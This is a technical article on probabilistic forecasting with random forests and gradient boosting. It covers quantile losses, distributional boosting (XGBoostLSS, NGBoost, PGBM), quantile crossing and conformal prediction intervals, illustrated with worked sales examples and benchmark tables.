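In the early 2010s, Amazon used quantile regression forests to forecast demand for products with little or no sales history. According to Januschowski and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at Amazon, the forests could learn from similar products without a separate step to find them. But many inputs apply only to certain kinds of products, such as binding type for books or platform for video games, so most inputs were missing for most products.

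Meinshausen's method assumes that every case reaches a leaf, but a new product could get stuck partway down a tree even after Amazon's developers added a third branch for missing values to the yes/no questions. The obvious solution is to pool all the training cases below that point with the cases from the other trees, but this gives the least informative trees the most weight. When a product stops near the top of a tree, only a few questions have narrowed down the training cases, so the many that remain are a poor guide. If a product stops at a node with 1,000 cases in one tree and reaches leaves with 3 and 2 cases in two others, the first tree supplies more than 99% of the pool.

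Amazon therefore drew at random, with replacement, the same number of cases from each tree and read the quantiles from the combined draws. In effect, this restores the equal weight each tree has in Meinshausen's formula.

The developers also had to adapt the algorithm to large datasets. To find the best split, it has to sort the cases, which becomes very slow with more than about 10 million of them. The developers therefore used only a small sample of the cases for splits near the top of each tree. This made training faster and usually made the forecasts more accurate. Deep-learning models eventually replaced the forests, but only after what Januschowski and colleagues call "intense research".

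## Training gradient boosting to predict a distribution

A random forest can supply a predictive distribution because its leaves contain past outcomes that can be pooled, whereas the leaves of a boosted model contain corrections to earlier forecasts. Two days may share a leaf of the hundredth tree because the first 99 trees left both forecasts 1 unit too low, even though the shop sold 10 units on one day and 300 on the other. Pooling their sales would not give a sensible distribution for a new day in that leaf. Boosting therefore has to estimate quantiles or the parameters of a chosen family of distributions during training, or track how much the corrections vary.

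### One model per quantile

A forecaster can replace squared error with the pinball loss at level τ and train a boosted model for that quantile. The gradient of the loss with respect to the forecast is

−τ if the outcome is above the forecast

1 − τ if the outcome is at or below the forecast

Leaves A and B together hold 20 sales figures, and the two leaves have the same mean but different spreads. The pooled 0.9 quantile is 3, so boosting at level 0.9 starts from that prediction. Only two figures exceed 3, the 5 and the 12, both in leaf A. The average gradient is therefore −0.1 in leaf A and 0.1 in leaf B, so the first tree can separate the two products. Squared error cannot separate them because their means are equal.

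The gradient shows only the direction of each miss, so the 5 and the 12 have the same gradient, although the 12 is much further from the forecast. Friedman's version of boosting therefore uses the gradients to choose the splits, then gives each leaf the correction that minimises the loss there. For the pinball loss, this correction is the τ quantile of the leaf's remaining errors. It is +2 in leaf A and −1 in leaf B, so a full step gives the correct 0.9 quantiles, 5 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts move to 3.2 and 2.9.

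This approach assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. But each quantile level needs its own model, and the models give no information beyond the outermost levels.

### The missing second derivative

XGBoost normally calculates a leaf's correction differently, using the second derivative of the loss as well as the first. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, give the formula as

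correction = −(sum of *g*) / (sum of *h* + λ)

where *g* is the first derivative for each case in the leaf, *h* is the second derivative, and λ is a setting that shrinks the corrections. If the loss is half the squared error, every *h* is 1, and the correction is close to the average residual.

The pinball loss consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except where they meet, where it is undefined. If λ is also zero, the formula divides by zero. If λ is 1, the correction in leaf A is +1, because the gradients sum to −1. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the correction would be +100, although the distribution has not changed.

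Yao and Franklin (2026) report in *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* that XGBoost's built-in quantile option sets *h* to 1 by default. Sluijterman and colleagues add that it relies on line searches, which look for the step that lowers the loss most. This approach makes training possible but gives up the benefit of second derivatives. März and Kneib cite a 2021 comparison in which boosting with second derivatives was more accurate on most data sets.

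Another solution is to round off the corner of the pinball loss. Sluijterman and colleagues propose the arctan pinball loss. For an error *u*, the outcome minus the forecast, it is

loss = (τ − 0.5 + arctan(*u* / *s*) / π) × *u* + *s* / π

where *s* controls the amount of smoothing. Its second derivative is always positive and shrinks slowly as the error grows. An older smooth version, based on an exponential function, also has a positive second derivative, but it vanishes quickly. When *s* is 0.1 and the forecast misses by 2, the arctan version's second derivative is nearly 2,000 times as large. (The targets should first be rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so that the same *s* suits different data sets.)

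Smoothing also biases high quantiles upward and low quantiles downward. This bias widens the prediction intervals and grows with *s*.

### Quantile crossing

The value of a distribution's 90% quantile can't be below that of its 50% quantile, and the same holds for any higher and lower quantile, but models trained separately for each quantile may predict values that break this rule. Suppose a shop sells 10 units on each of three cold days, 15 on a mild day and 20 on each of three warm days. Temperature is the only input, each tree makes one split, and the learning rate is 1.

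- The 0.4 model starts from the pooled 0.4 quantile, which is 10. The mild and warm days are above it, so the tree separates them from the cold days. The 0.4 quantile of their sales is 20.
- The 0.5 model starts from the median, 15. Only the warm days are above it, so the tree groups the mild day with the cold days. The median of their sales is 10.

For a mild day, the 0.4 quantile is therefore 20 and the median is 10. No distribution has these quantiles, because a 0.4 quantile cannot be greater than the median. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first round would give a 0.4 quantile of 11 and a median of 14.5, which do not cross, but the forecasts could still cross in later rounds.

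Sluijterman and colleagues measured quantile crossing on six public data sets, with ten quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95. They compared XGBoost's separate models with a single arctan-loss model whose trees had the same splits for every level. The table shows the percentage of neighbouring quantiles that crossed and the coverage of the 90% prediction intervals, with *s* set to 0.1.

| Data set | Crossing, separate models | Crossing, shared trees | Coverage, separate models | Coverage, shared trees |
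|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 20.2% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 97.1% |
| Concrete | 16.1% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 86.1% |
| Kin8nm | 11.0% | 0.6% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Boston housing | 18.5% | 0.7% | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| Yacht | 29.8% | 0.0% | 69.2% | 95.5% |
| Wine | 5.3% | 2.2% | 61.2% | 88.7% |

Shared trees greatly reduced crossing, but the two methods had similar average pinball loss. Coverage on the wine data was poor, but many outcomes fell only just outside the intervals because the 0.05 quantiles were slightly but consistently too high. On four Dutch electricity substations, both methods covered only 77% to 88% of outcomes. Sluijterman and colleagues suspect that the trees could not extrapolate to conditions missing from three months of data.

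Quantiles can still cross when they share trees. Suppose a leaf contains one outcome, 20, and the current 0.85 and 0.95 quantiles are 19.9 and 20.1. With *h* set to 1, λ to 0 and a learning rate of 0.3, the 0.85 quantile rises by 0.3 × 0.85 to 20.155 and the 0.95 quantile falls by 0.3 × 0.05 to 20.085, so the 0.85 quantile is now the higher of the two.

Preventing crossing can also reduce accuracy. Yao and Franklin forecast air pollution at 53 sites in northern California during 2018, a year of severe wildfires, testing on sites left out of training. With shared trees, XGBoost's ordinary quantile loss gave crossed quantiles in 22% of cases but had the lowest CRPS, at 1.18. The arctan loss with *s* at 0.1 reduced crossing to 2%, with a CRPS of 1.20. Yao and Franklin's own smoothing method eliminated crossing at a medium setting, but its CRPS was at least 1.36. Smoothing the arctan loss heavily,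 with *s* at 1, raised its CRPS to 2.85.

Repairing the quantiles after training is often simpler. Sorting changes the mild day's quantiles from 20 and 10 to 10 and 20. Isotonic regression replaces them with the closest list of numbers that never decreases, here 15 and 15. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues, 2026) uses isotonic regression and cites a proof that it never increases the total pinball loss over an evenly spaced set of levels. Neither repair adds information, so the quantiles may still be inaccurate.

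### Boosting the parameters of a distribution

If the forecaster assumes a family of distributions, boosting only has to estimate its parameters. *XGBoostLSS* (März, 2019) adapted XGBoost to do this. LSS stands for location, scale and shape, the features that the parameters describe. *CatBoostLSS* (2020) extended the idea to CatBoost, and März and Kneib later covered LightGBM too.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood of an outcome *y* is

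log *f*(*y*) = −½ log(2π) − log σ − (*y* − μ)² / (2σ²)

Training minimises the negative of this quantity. One series of trees estimates μ, and another estimates log σ rather than σ, because σ is then positive whatever number the trees return. The gradients of the loss are

for μ: −(*y* − μ) / σ²

for log σ: 1 − (*y* − μ)² / σ²

The second gradient is negative when the outcome is more than one standard deviation from the mean, so moving against it increases σ.

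The 20 sales figures from leaves A and B have a mean of 2 and a variance of 7, so training starts with μ at 2 and σ at 2.65. The average gradient for μ is zero in both leaves. For log σ, it is 1 − 13.8/7 = −0.97 in leaf A and 1 − 0.2/7 = 0.97 in leaf B, so the tree for log σ separates them. If each leaf's correction is the average negative gradient and the learning rate is 0.1, σ rises to 2.92 in leaf A and falls to 2.40 in leaf B. After many rounds, σ approaches the true values of 3.7 in leaf A and 0.45 in leaf B.

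Hothorn and Zeileis's quantile regression forest had missed a jump in variance in a simulation, and März and Kneib tested their own models on a slightly modified version of it. With 7,000 training cases, models that assumed a normal distribution recovered the changes in spread and ignored the ten irrelevant inputs. The simulated data did follow a normal distribution, which made the task easier.

Quantiles from one fitted distribution cannot cross. Each boosting round fits one tree per distribution parameter, so a normal model needs two trees per round however many quantiles the forecaster wants.

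### What the natural gradient corrects

With the ordinary gradients above, the size of each update depends on the units of the data. Suppose the current forecast has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and the outcome is 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean rises by 0.1 × 20/100 = 0.02 units. If the shop records sales in tens, the error becomes 2 and the variance 1, so the mean rises by 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.2 tens, or 2 units, which is a hundred times as far.

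Duan, Avati and colleagues (2020), in *NGBoost*, solve this problem with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. Moving the mean by 1 barely changes a distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but completely changes one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The natural gradient allows for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the distribution responds to each parameter. For the normal distribution, this means multiplying the gradient for μ by σ² and halving the gradient for log σ:

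for μ: −(*y* − μ)

for log σ: ½ × [1 − (*y* − μ)² / σ²]

The table shows one update from a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and each case in its own leaf.

| Outcome | Ordinary gradient: mean | Standard deviation | Natural gradient: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.00 | 9.0 | 20.00 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 20.02 | 13.5 | 22.00 | 11.6 |

With the ordinary gradient, the model fits the outcome of 40 almost entirely by widening the distribution and hardly corrects the mean. It quickly narrows the distribution for the outcome of 20, which happened to equal the starting mean. Duan and colleagues found that such "lucky" cases dominated training, so the model overfitted them and underfitted the rest. The natural gradient corrects the means and the spreads at similar speeds.

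NGBoost starts by fitting one distribution to all the training outcomes, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the natural gradient for every case and parameter.
2. Fit one tree per parameter to these gradients.
3. Start with a scaling factor of 1 and halve it until the step lowers the total loss.
4. Move every case's parameters against the trees' outputs, multiplied by the scaling factor and the learning rate.

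The loss can be the negative log-likelihood or another proper scoring rule. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026), for example, trains NGBoost with the CRPS to forecast the mean and standard deviation of electricity prices.

Duan and colleagues compared versions of their method on ten data sets. The natural gradient gave a better likelihood than the ordinary gradient on nine of them. On seven, training with the ordinary gradient gave worse forecasts when the standard deviation could vary with the inputs than when it was held constant. So a more flexible model can do worse than a simpler one if its training is poorly balanced.

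A version with second derivatives usually did worse still. For log σ, the second derivative is 2(*y* − μ)² / σ², which is zero if the outcome equals the mean. NGBoost instead uses the average of this derivative under the forecast distribution, which is always 2. However, XGBoostLSS and its relatives use second derivatives successfully with different training settings.

NGBoost's mean forecasts were less accurate than those of standard gradient boosting on nine of ten data sets, with a root mean squared error 2% to 26% higher. On the tenth, the errors were equal to two decimal places. Duan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to NGBoost's different training goal and less extensive tuning. A user who needs the best possible mean can train a separate model for it.

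The natural gradient also requires a Fisher information matrix that the software can invert. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) adapts NGBoost to a distribution with four parameters, but uses ordinary gradients because the only available estimate of the matrix does not give a valid natural gradient. For common families with one or two parameters, inverting the matrix takes little computation, and the main extra work is fitting the additional tree for each parameter.

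### When the family is wrong

XGBoostLSS and NGBoost can fit every parameter well and still give a bad forecast if the true distribution has a different shape from the one chosen for the model. For leaf A, the best normal distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.7. It gives a 30% chance of negative sales and a 0.9 quantile of 6.8 instead of 5. For the café that serves either about 60 or about 300 customers, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives a 64% chance of between 70 and 290 customers, although the café never serves a number in that range.

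The forecaster can choose a more suitable family, such as one for counts with many zeros. März and Kneib suggest comparing how well different families fit the pooled training outcomes. This check can mislead, because the pooled outcomes may have a different shape from the outcomes for any given inputs. If the café's model has the concert schedule as an input, the outcomes for each kind of evening may have a single peak even though the pooled data have two. In März and Kneib's simulation, a flexible distribution fitted the pooled outcomes far better than a normal one, but the true distribution for any given input was normal, and the models that used a normal distribution followed the true quantiles more closely. It is safer to train a model with each plausible family and compare their forecasts on a later validation period.

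*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which forecasts armed conflict, includes NGBoost alongside quantile regression forests and distributional random forests, which do not assume a family.

### Random corrections in a single ensemble

*Probabilistic Gradient Boosting Machines for Large-Scale Probabilistic Regression* (Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke, 2021) introduces PGBM, which trains one boosted model, usually with squared error, and grows no extra trees. PGBM treats the correction in each leaf as a random variable. The variable's mean is the usual correction, and its variance comes from the spread of the residuals in the leaf.

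To forecast a new case, PGBM adds up the means in the ordinary way and updates the variance after each tree:

new variance = old variance + ν² × *v* − 2νρ × √(old variance × *v*)

Here ν is the learning rate, *v* is the variance in the leaf, and ρ is a user-set correlation between successive trees. The last term slows the growth of the variance, because each tree partly cancels random errors in the earlier ones.

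The choice of ρ largely determines the width of the forecast. Suppose every leaf has a variance of 9 and the learning rate is 0.1. If ρ is zero, each tree adds 0.09 to the forecast's variance, which reaches 9 after 100 trees and 90 after 1,000, even though the outcomes are no noisier. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation eventually settles at 3, which matches the residuals. If ρ is 0.03, it settles at 5. Sprangers and colleagues found that values between 0.02 and 0.07 typically worked well, and recommend tuning ρ on validation data.

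After training, the user picks a distribution family and matches it to the estimated mean and variance. The user can compare families without retraining, although Sprangers and colleagues found that tuning ρ usually mattered more than the choice of family. The mean and variance must fully determine the distribution, so the method cannot learn how skewness changes with the inputs. Growing trees with squared error would also not favor a split between leaves A and B, so PGBM could give both products the same variance.

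In the original tests, PGBM's CRPS was about 15% lower than NGBoost's on average. Its point forecasts were nearly 20% more accurate than NGBoost's and about 3% less accurate than LightGBM's. On a data set with 10.5 million cases, NGBoost took 148 times as long to train as PGBM did on a graphics processor. Most of this difference came from the hardware, because PGBM itself took 102 times as long on an ordinary processor as on the graphics processor. With 1,599 cases, NGBoost was the fastest of the three.

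März and Kneib obtained a different ranking a year later. They compared six methods on six data sets without tuning the models, and PGBM had the worst average rank while their own normal models had the best. NGBoost and the normal models both ran for 1,000 rounds, but NGBoost used a learning rate of 0.01 rather than 0.1, so it may have needed more rounds. The rankings in these papers, which introduced the methods, depend too much on such settings to guide a choice between current versions.

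### Boosted normalizing flows

März and Kneib also offer a way to avoid choosing a family. A normalizing flow turns a simple distribution into a complicated one by stretching and squeezing its scale. If *h* is an increasing function that converts outcomes to the scale of a standard normal distribution, then

*F*(*y*) = Φ(*h*(*y*))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the café, *h* would rise steeply between 50 and 70 customers, stay almost flat at zero until 290, and rise steeply again. Since Φ(0) is 0.5, this puts half of the probability on each peak and almost none between them.

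März and Kneib build *h* by adding together smooth curves, called Bernstein polynomials, with increasing weights. The boosted trees estimate these weights and four numbers that shift and rescale the outcomes, so the shape of *h* can change with the inputs. The distribution stays close to normal if *h* uses few curves and reproduces the training outcomes if it uses too many.

This flexibility helped on a protein data set with 45,730 cases and a two-peaked distribution. Using LightGBM, the flow had a CRPS of 1.90, compared with 1.99 for the normal model. But it took 26 minutes to train instead of about 8 seconds, which März and Kneib attribute to its 14 parameters, compared with the normal model's two, and to the slow automatic calculation of derivatives. On a yacht data set with 308 cases, the flow did worse than the normal model, with a CRPS of 10.7 compared with 5.7. A flow therefore needs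 enough data to estimate the shape, and a clear departure from the standard families to justify the extra training time.

### One tree for all quantiles

Chapelle and colleagues return to quantiles but reduce the cost of estimating many of them. Their parallel gradient boosting grows one tree per round, whatever the number of levels:

1. Start every quantile forecast at the corresponding quantile of all the training outcomes.
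2. Pick one level at random and fit a tree to the gradients of its pinball loss.
3. Keep the tree's splits, and find the best correction in each leaf for every level.
4. Multiply the corrections by the learning rate, add them to the forecasts and repeat.

In the example with the mild day, the 0.4 and 0.5 models crossed because their trees split in different places. With a shared tree and a learning rate of 1, both quantiles become 20 if the algorithm picks level 0.4, and 10 if it picks level 0.5. Neither forecast is accurate after one round, but they do not cross. Crossing can still occur with many levels, so Chapelle and colleagues correct it with isotonic regression.

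To obtain a full distribution, they interpolate between the quantiles and smooth the resulting density. They use 20 quantile levels or twice the square root of the number of training cases, whichever is larger, so 2,500 cases give 100 levels. The smoothing also extends the distribution beyond the outermost quantiles, but the smoothing formula determines the shape of these tails, rather than observed extremes.

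Chapelle and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest training loss its trees can achieve if the loss is smooth. The pinball loss has a corner, so the proof does not cover their main application, where the evidence is experimental.

On baseball salary data, parallel boosting and XGBoost had similar errors for every number of quantiles. XGBoost took more than 50 times as long to train for 128 quantiles as for one, while parallel boosting took about as long for several tens of quantiles as for one. In a simulation with 20 quantiles, more than half of XGBoost's quantile curves crossed another, and none of parallel boosting's did.

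The method also responded to changes in spread. In another simulation, with 2,000 cases and 15 inputs, one input affected the mean and another affected only the variance. Chapelle and colleagues removed each input in turn to see how much the forecasts changed. Parallel boosting clearly relied on both of these inputs, whereas a distributional random forest relied mainly on the one that affected the mean.

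They then compared four methods that do not assume a standard family of distributions, using ten medical data sets of 97 to 5,875 cases each. They trained on half of each data set and tested on the other half, repeating the split 50 times. FlexCode builds a density from a sum of waves, and LinCDE boosts specialised trees. The table gives the average CRPS for five of the ten data sets.

| Data set | Cases | Distributional forest | FlexCode | LinCDE | Parallel boosting |
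|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 97 | 0.561 | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 333 | 0.548 | 0.486 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Obstetrics | 823 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.174 |
| COVID | 870 | 0.553 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| Parkinson | 5,875 | 0.075 | 0.291 | 0.171 | 0.055 |

Parallel boosting had the lowest error on five of the ten data sets and beat the distributional forest on eight, though some differences were tiny, as on the COVID data. The comparison favoured parallel boosting where values were missing, as about a fifth were in the obstetrics data. Parallel boosting handles missing values directly, but for the other methods Chapelle and colleagues had to fill them in with averages or the most common category.

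Parallel boosting was usually fast, taking 2.8 seconds on the obstetrics data against 13.6 for the forest. On the Parkinson data it took 46 seconds, against 86 for the forest. FlexCode took only 6, but its error was five times as large. Chapelle and colleagues did not test NGBoost, XGBoostLSS or PGBM, so their results do not show whether parallel boosting improves on models that assume a suitable family of distributions.

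## Prediction intervals around an existing point forecast

A forecaster with a well-tuned random forest or boosted model may not want to replace it with one that predicts a distribution. The forecaster can instead use the model's past errors, which show how far its forecasts tend to miss, to put a prediction interval around each new forecast. The simplest intervals need no retraining, but they are equally wide for easy and difficult cases.

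### What a prediction interval leaves out

A prediction interval is a range, computed in advance, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If the range runs from *L* to *U* and α is the acceptable miss rate, a valid interval satisfies

probability that *L* ≤ *y* ≤ *U* is at least 1 − α

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1. The interval concerns the next outcome, unlike a confidence interval, which concerns the conditional mean.

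Suppose a shop's 90% interval for tomorrow's sales runs from 10 to 30 units. The likely values may cluster around 20 or, like the café's customer counts, near the two ends. Sales outside the interval could be 31 or 300. The interval also doesn't determine the probability of other events, such as selling more than 20 units. If 5% of the probability lies below 10 and 5% above 30, the chance of selling more than 20 could be anything from 5% to 95%. The equal split is itself an assumption, because the definition of a 90% interval only limits the total probability outside it.

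Intervals at many levels fill in these gaps, because their ends are quantiles if each interval leaves equal probability on both sides.

### Average and conditional coverage

Average coverage, also called marginal coverage, is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, averaged over all the cases the forecaster may meet. Conditional coverage is the same probability for cases with particular input values. Suppose 10 of every 13 days are quiet and the other 3 are volatile. If the intervals contain 99% of outcomes on quiet days and 60% on volatile days, their average coverage is

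(10 × 99% + 3 × 60%) / 13 = 90%

The intervals meet their target, yet 92% of the misses happen on volatile days.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, and the ranges have 95% average coverage. If patients under 25 make up at most 5% of the total, the ranges could be wrong for every one of them, because higher coverage among older patients can keep the average at 95%.

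### Intervals from past errors

The oldest method takes the model's past errors (outcome minus forecast) and adds their 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles to each new forecast. If those quantiles are −6 and 9, a forecast of 20 gets an interval from 14 to 29. The errors must come from cases the model did not train on, because a boosted model that has partly memorised its training outcomes makes much smaller errors on them than it will on new cases.

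A random forest's out-of-bag errors are suitable for building prediction intervals around its point forecasts, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2020. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) reports that these intervals reach their stated coverage as the amount of data grows and are narrower than those of quantile regression forests. However, the intervals have the same width for every forecast. With time series, errors from a later validation period are safer to use than out-of-bag errors.

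### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns this recipe into a guarantee that holds for a limited number of held-out cases. The split version, as Barber and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute errors of its forecasts on the *n* cases in the other part.
3. Calculate (1 − α) × (*n* + 1), round it up to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*-th smallest error as the half-width of every interval.

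With 19 held-out errors and a 90% target, *k* is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the four largest errors are 7, 8, 9 and 14, the 18th smallest is 9. A forecast of 20 then gets an interval from 11 to 29, and a forecast of 50 gets one from 41 to 59.

Ranking the new case's error with the 19 old ones shows why this works. If the new case is no different from the held-out cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The outcome falls inside the interval when the error is in one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

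Higher coverage levels require more held-out cases. The minimum is 9 errors for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only eight errors and a 90% target, the rule would use the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval is infinitely wide.

The 90% coverage is also an average over the sets of held-out cases the forecaster might have drawn. With 19 independent errors, there is about an 8% chance that the half-width covers less than 80% of future outcomes. With 999, the coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

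### Trends and changing conditions

The ranking argument requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive values of a time series often are not.

The guarantee fails for the product whose sales rise by 2 units a week and reach 300 in week 100, while the tree ensemble's forecast stays at 296. If the shop uses weeks 101 to 119 as its held-out cases, the errors grow from 6 to 42 and the 18th smallest is 40, so the 90% interval runs from 256 to 336. Sales reach 340 in week 120 and keep rising, so the interval misses every week from then on. The guarantee assumes that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, but with this trend it is certain to be the largest.

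Changing conditions can cause the same problem even without a trend. For example, errors from a calm summer produce an interval that is too narrow for a volatile December.

Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, describe a common remedy called adaptive conformal inference. It changes the miss rate used to build the interval after each outcome:

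α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a γ of 0.05, a miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next interval is built for 94.5% coverage. A hit raises α_t by 0.005.

Adding up the updates over *T* forecasts gives

share of misses = α + (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γ × *T*)

The last term shrinks because α_t cannot drift far. When α_t is zero or less, the interval includes every possible value and cannot miss, and when α_t is one or more, the interval is empty and always misses. After 1,000 forecasts in this example, the share of misses must be within 2 percentage points of 10%, whatever the data.

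Even this guarantee can be worthless. In the sales example, each new error is larger than all the earlier ones, so any finite interval built from past errors misses. The rule would reach 90% coverage by issuing nine infinitely wide intervals for every miss, so the shop first needs a better point forecast.

Errors also tend to grow with the horizon, so the forecaster needs separate widths for one day ahead and one week ahead. Nixtla's *Probabilistic forecasting*, part of the documentation for a Python library, shows how to do this. The software forecasts several past periods and uses its errors at each step to set the width for that step. In its example, which uses a linear model and ten past periods, the 95% interval for one hourly series extends 22 units either side of the forecast for the first hour and 62 units for the fifth. Ten periods give only ten errors per series at each step, and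 split conformal prediction needs at least 19 for a 95% interval. Nixtla also warns that most prediction intervals are too narrow in practice, because models do not account for every source of uncertainty. Each of these intervals covers a single step, and a band meant to contain the whole path has to be wider.

### Letting the width vary

Split conformal prediction adds almost no computation (*Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, 2026), but the width of its intervals does not depend on the inputs. Suppose half of all days are quiet and half are volatile, and a model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 on quiet days and 10 on volatile days. The ideal 90% intervals extend 3.3 units either side of the forecast on quiet days and 16.4 on volatile days. Fixed-width intervals must extend 12.8 units either side to cover 90% of outcomes overall.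 They cover practically every outcome on quiet days but only 80% on volatile days, and they are 30% wider on average than the ideal intervals.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, solve this problem by starting from two quantile forecasts instead of a mean. For a 90% interval, these are usually the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. An existing random forest can supply both from the outcomes in its leaves, whereas a boosted model needs additional training. For each held-out case, the method computes the score

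*E* = the larger of (lower quantile − *y*) and (*y* − upper quantile)

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside. The method then picks the *k*-th smallest score by the same rule as before and moves both ends of every range outwards by that amount.

If the quantiles for a quiet day are 18 and 22 and the outcome is 20, the score is −2. If the quantiles for a volatile day are 10 and 40 and the outcome is 45, the score is 5. Suppose the rule gives a score of 3. A new quiet day with the same quantiles then gets an interval from 15 to 25, and a new volatile day gets one from 7 to 43. A negative score would make the intervals narrower than the original quantile ranges.

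Average coverage is at least 90% for exchangeable cases, even if the quantile models are poor. If no two scores are equal, it is also at most 90% + 1/(*n* + 1), so the intervals are not overly conservative on average.

Romano and colleagues compared three kinds of 90% random-forest interval on simulated data with outliers and a spread that varied with the input.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
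|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, fixed width | 91.4% | 2.91 |
| Split conformal, errors scaled by a local estimate of their size | 91.7% | 2.86 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 91.1% | 1.99 |

The quantile method's intervals were about a third narrower than the fixed-width ones at nearly the same coverage. The forest had already estimated the quantiles well, so the conformal step barely changed them. The step can matter more elsewhere. In the paper's other experiments, uncorrected quantiles from neural networks covered far too few outcomes, while those from random forests were often too far apart. A forecaster can narrow the forest's intervals without losing the guarantee by using less extreme quantiles, chosen by cross-validation on the training part.

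The conformal step moves the ends of every interval by the same amount, so it corrects only average coverage. If the quantile models produce intervals that are too wide on quiet days and too narrow on volatile ones, the final intervals will have the same problem.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Ideally, a method would guarantee at least 90% coverage for every input value, whatever the true distribution. Barber and colleagues review proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that this is impossible in any useful sense, because when inputs vary continuously, as temperature does, the intervals must have infinite average width.

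This is because a forecaster hardly ever sees two days with exactly the same temperature. Ice-cream sales at 21.37°C could in principle behave quite differently from sales at 21.36°C. Nobody expects this, but ruling it out requires assuming that the distribution of sales changes gradually with temperature, so a guarantee without assumptions must also hold in that case.

A weaker guarantee might require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. These intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group.

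Guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance are much easier to obtain. If the shop knows beforehand which days will be volatile, it can apply split conformal prediction separately to those days and to the rest, and get 90% average coverage on each group. It needs enough held-out errors from both groups, and some volatile days may still be harder to cover than others. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that instead targets individual inputs, achieving approximate coverage by assuming that the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

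### Grouping cases by their forecasts

The level set forecaster of Hasson, Wang and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, relies on the assumption that cases with similar point forecasts have similar distributions. It works with any model that returns one number:

1. Use the trained model to forecast every training case, and sort the cases by their forecasts.
2. Starting from the lowest forecast, put cases into a group until it reaches a minimum size, such as 100, then start the next group. Cases with equal forecasts stay together, and a last group that is too small joins the one before it.
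3. For a new case, find the training forecast closest to its own forecast, and use the actual outcomes in that group as the predictive distribution.

Suppose six training cases have forecasts of 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 and 23, and outcomes of 9, 10, 14, 12, 22 and 31. With a minimum group size of three, the first three cases form one group and the last three form another. A new case with a forecast of 19 is closest to 20, so it joins the second group, and its predictive distribution gives 12, 22 and 31 a probability of one third each. Any pair of quantiles from this distribution forms a prediction interval.

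Hasson and colleagues proved that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the data grow, if the minimum group size is the square of the natural logarithm of the number of training cases (about 85 for 10,000 cases). The proof assumes that cases are independent and that the distribution changes gradually with the inputs. It also requires the point forecasts to approach the true conditional mean and to be densely spread across their range. Most importantly, cases with nearly equal conditional means must have nearly equal distributions.

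Leaves A and B, the two sets of ten sales figures from earlier, violate that last condition. Both have a forecast of 2, so the method pools their sales and gives both a 0.9 quantile of 3, although the correct values are 5 and 2. More data would not correct this. The method works better when the spread depends mainly on the level, as when sales vary more for popular products. Based on their results, Hasson and colleagues argue that the condition seems to hold quite generally in real data.

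They tested the method with XGBoost on ten data sets and compared it with fixed-width conformal intervals. The table shows six of the ten. The target coverage is 90%. The last two columns give the pinball loss for the 0.05 quantile, scaled by the size of the outcomes.

| Data set | Coverage, level set | Coverage, conformal | Loss, level set | Loss, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook 1 | 94.3% | 90.0% | 0.103 | 0.471 |
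| MEPS 19 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 0.100 | 0.633 |
| Bio | 87.6% | 90.0% | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Bike | 87.7% | 91.2% | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Community | 76.2% | 92.5% | 0.105 | 0.136 |
| Concrete | 76.7% | 86.9% | 0.036 | 0.031 |

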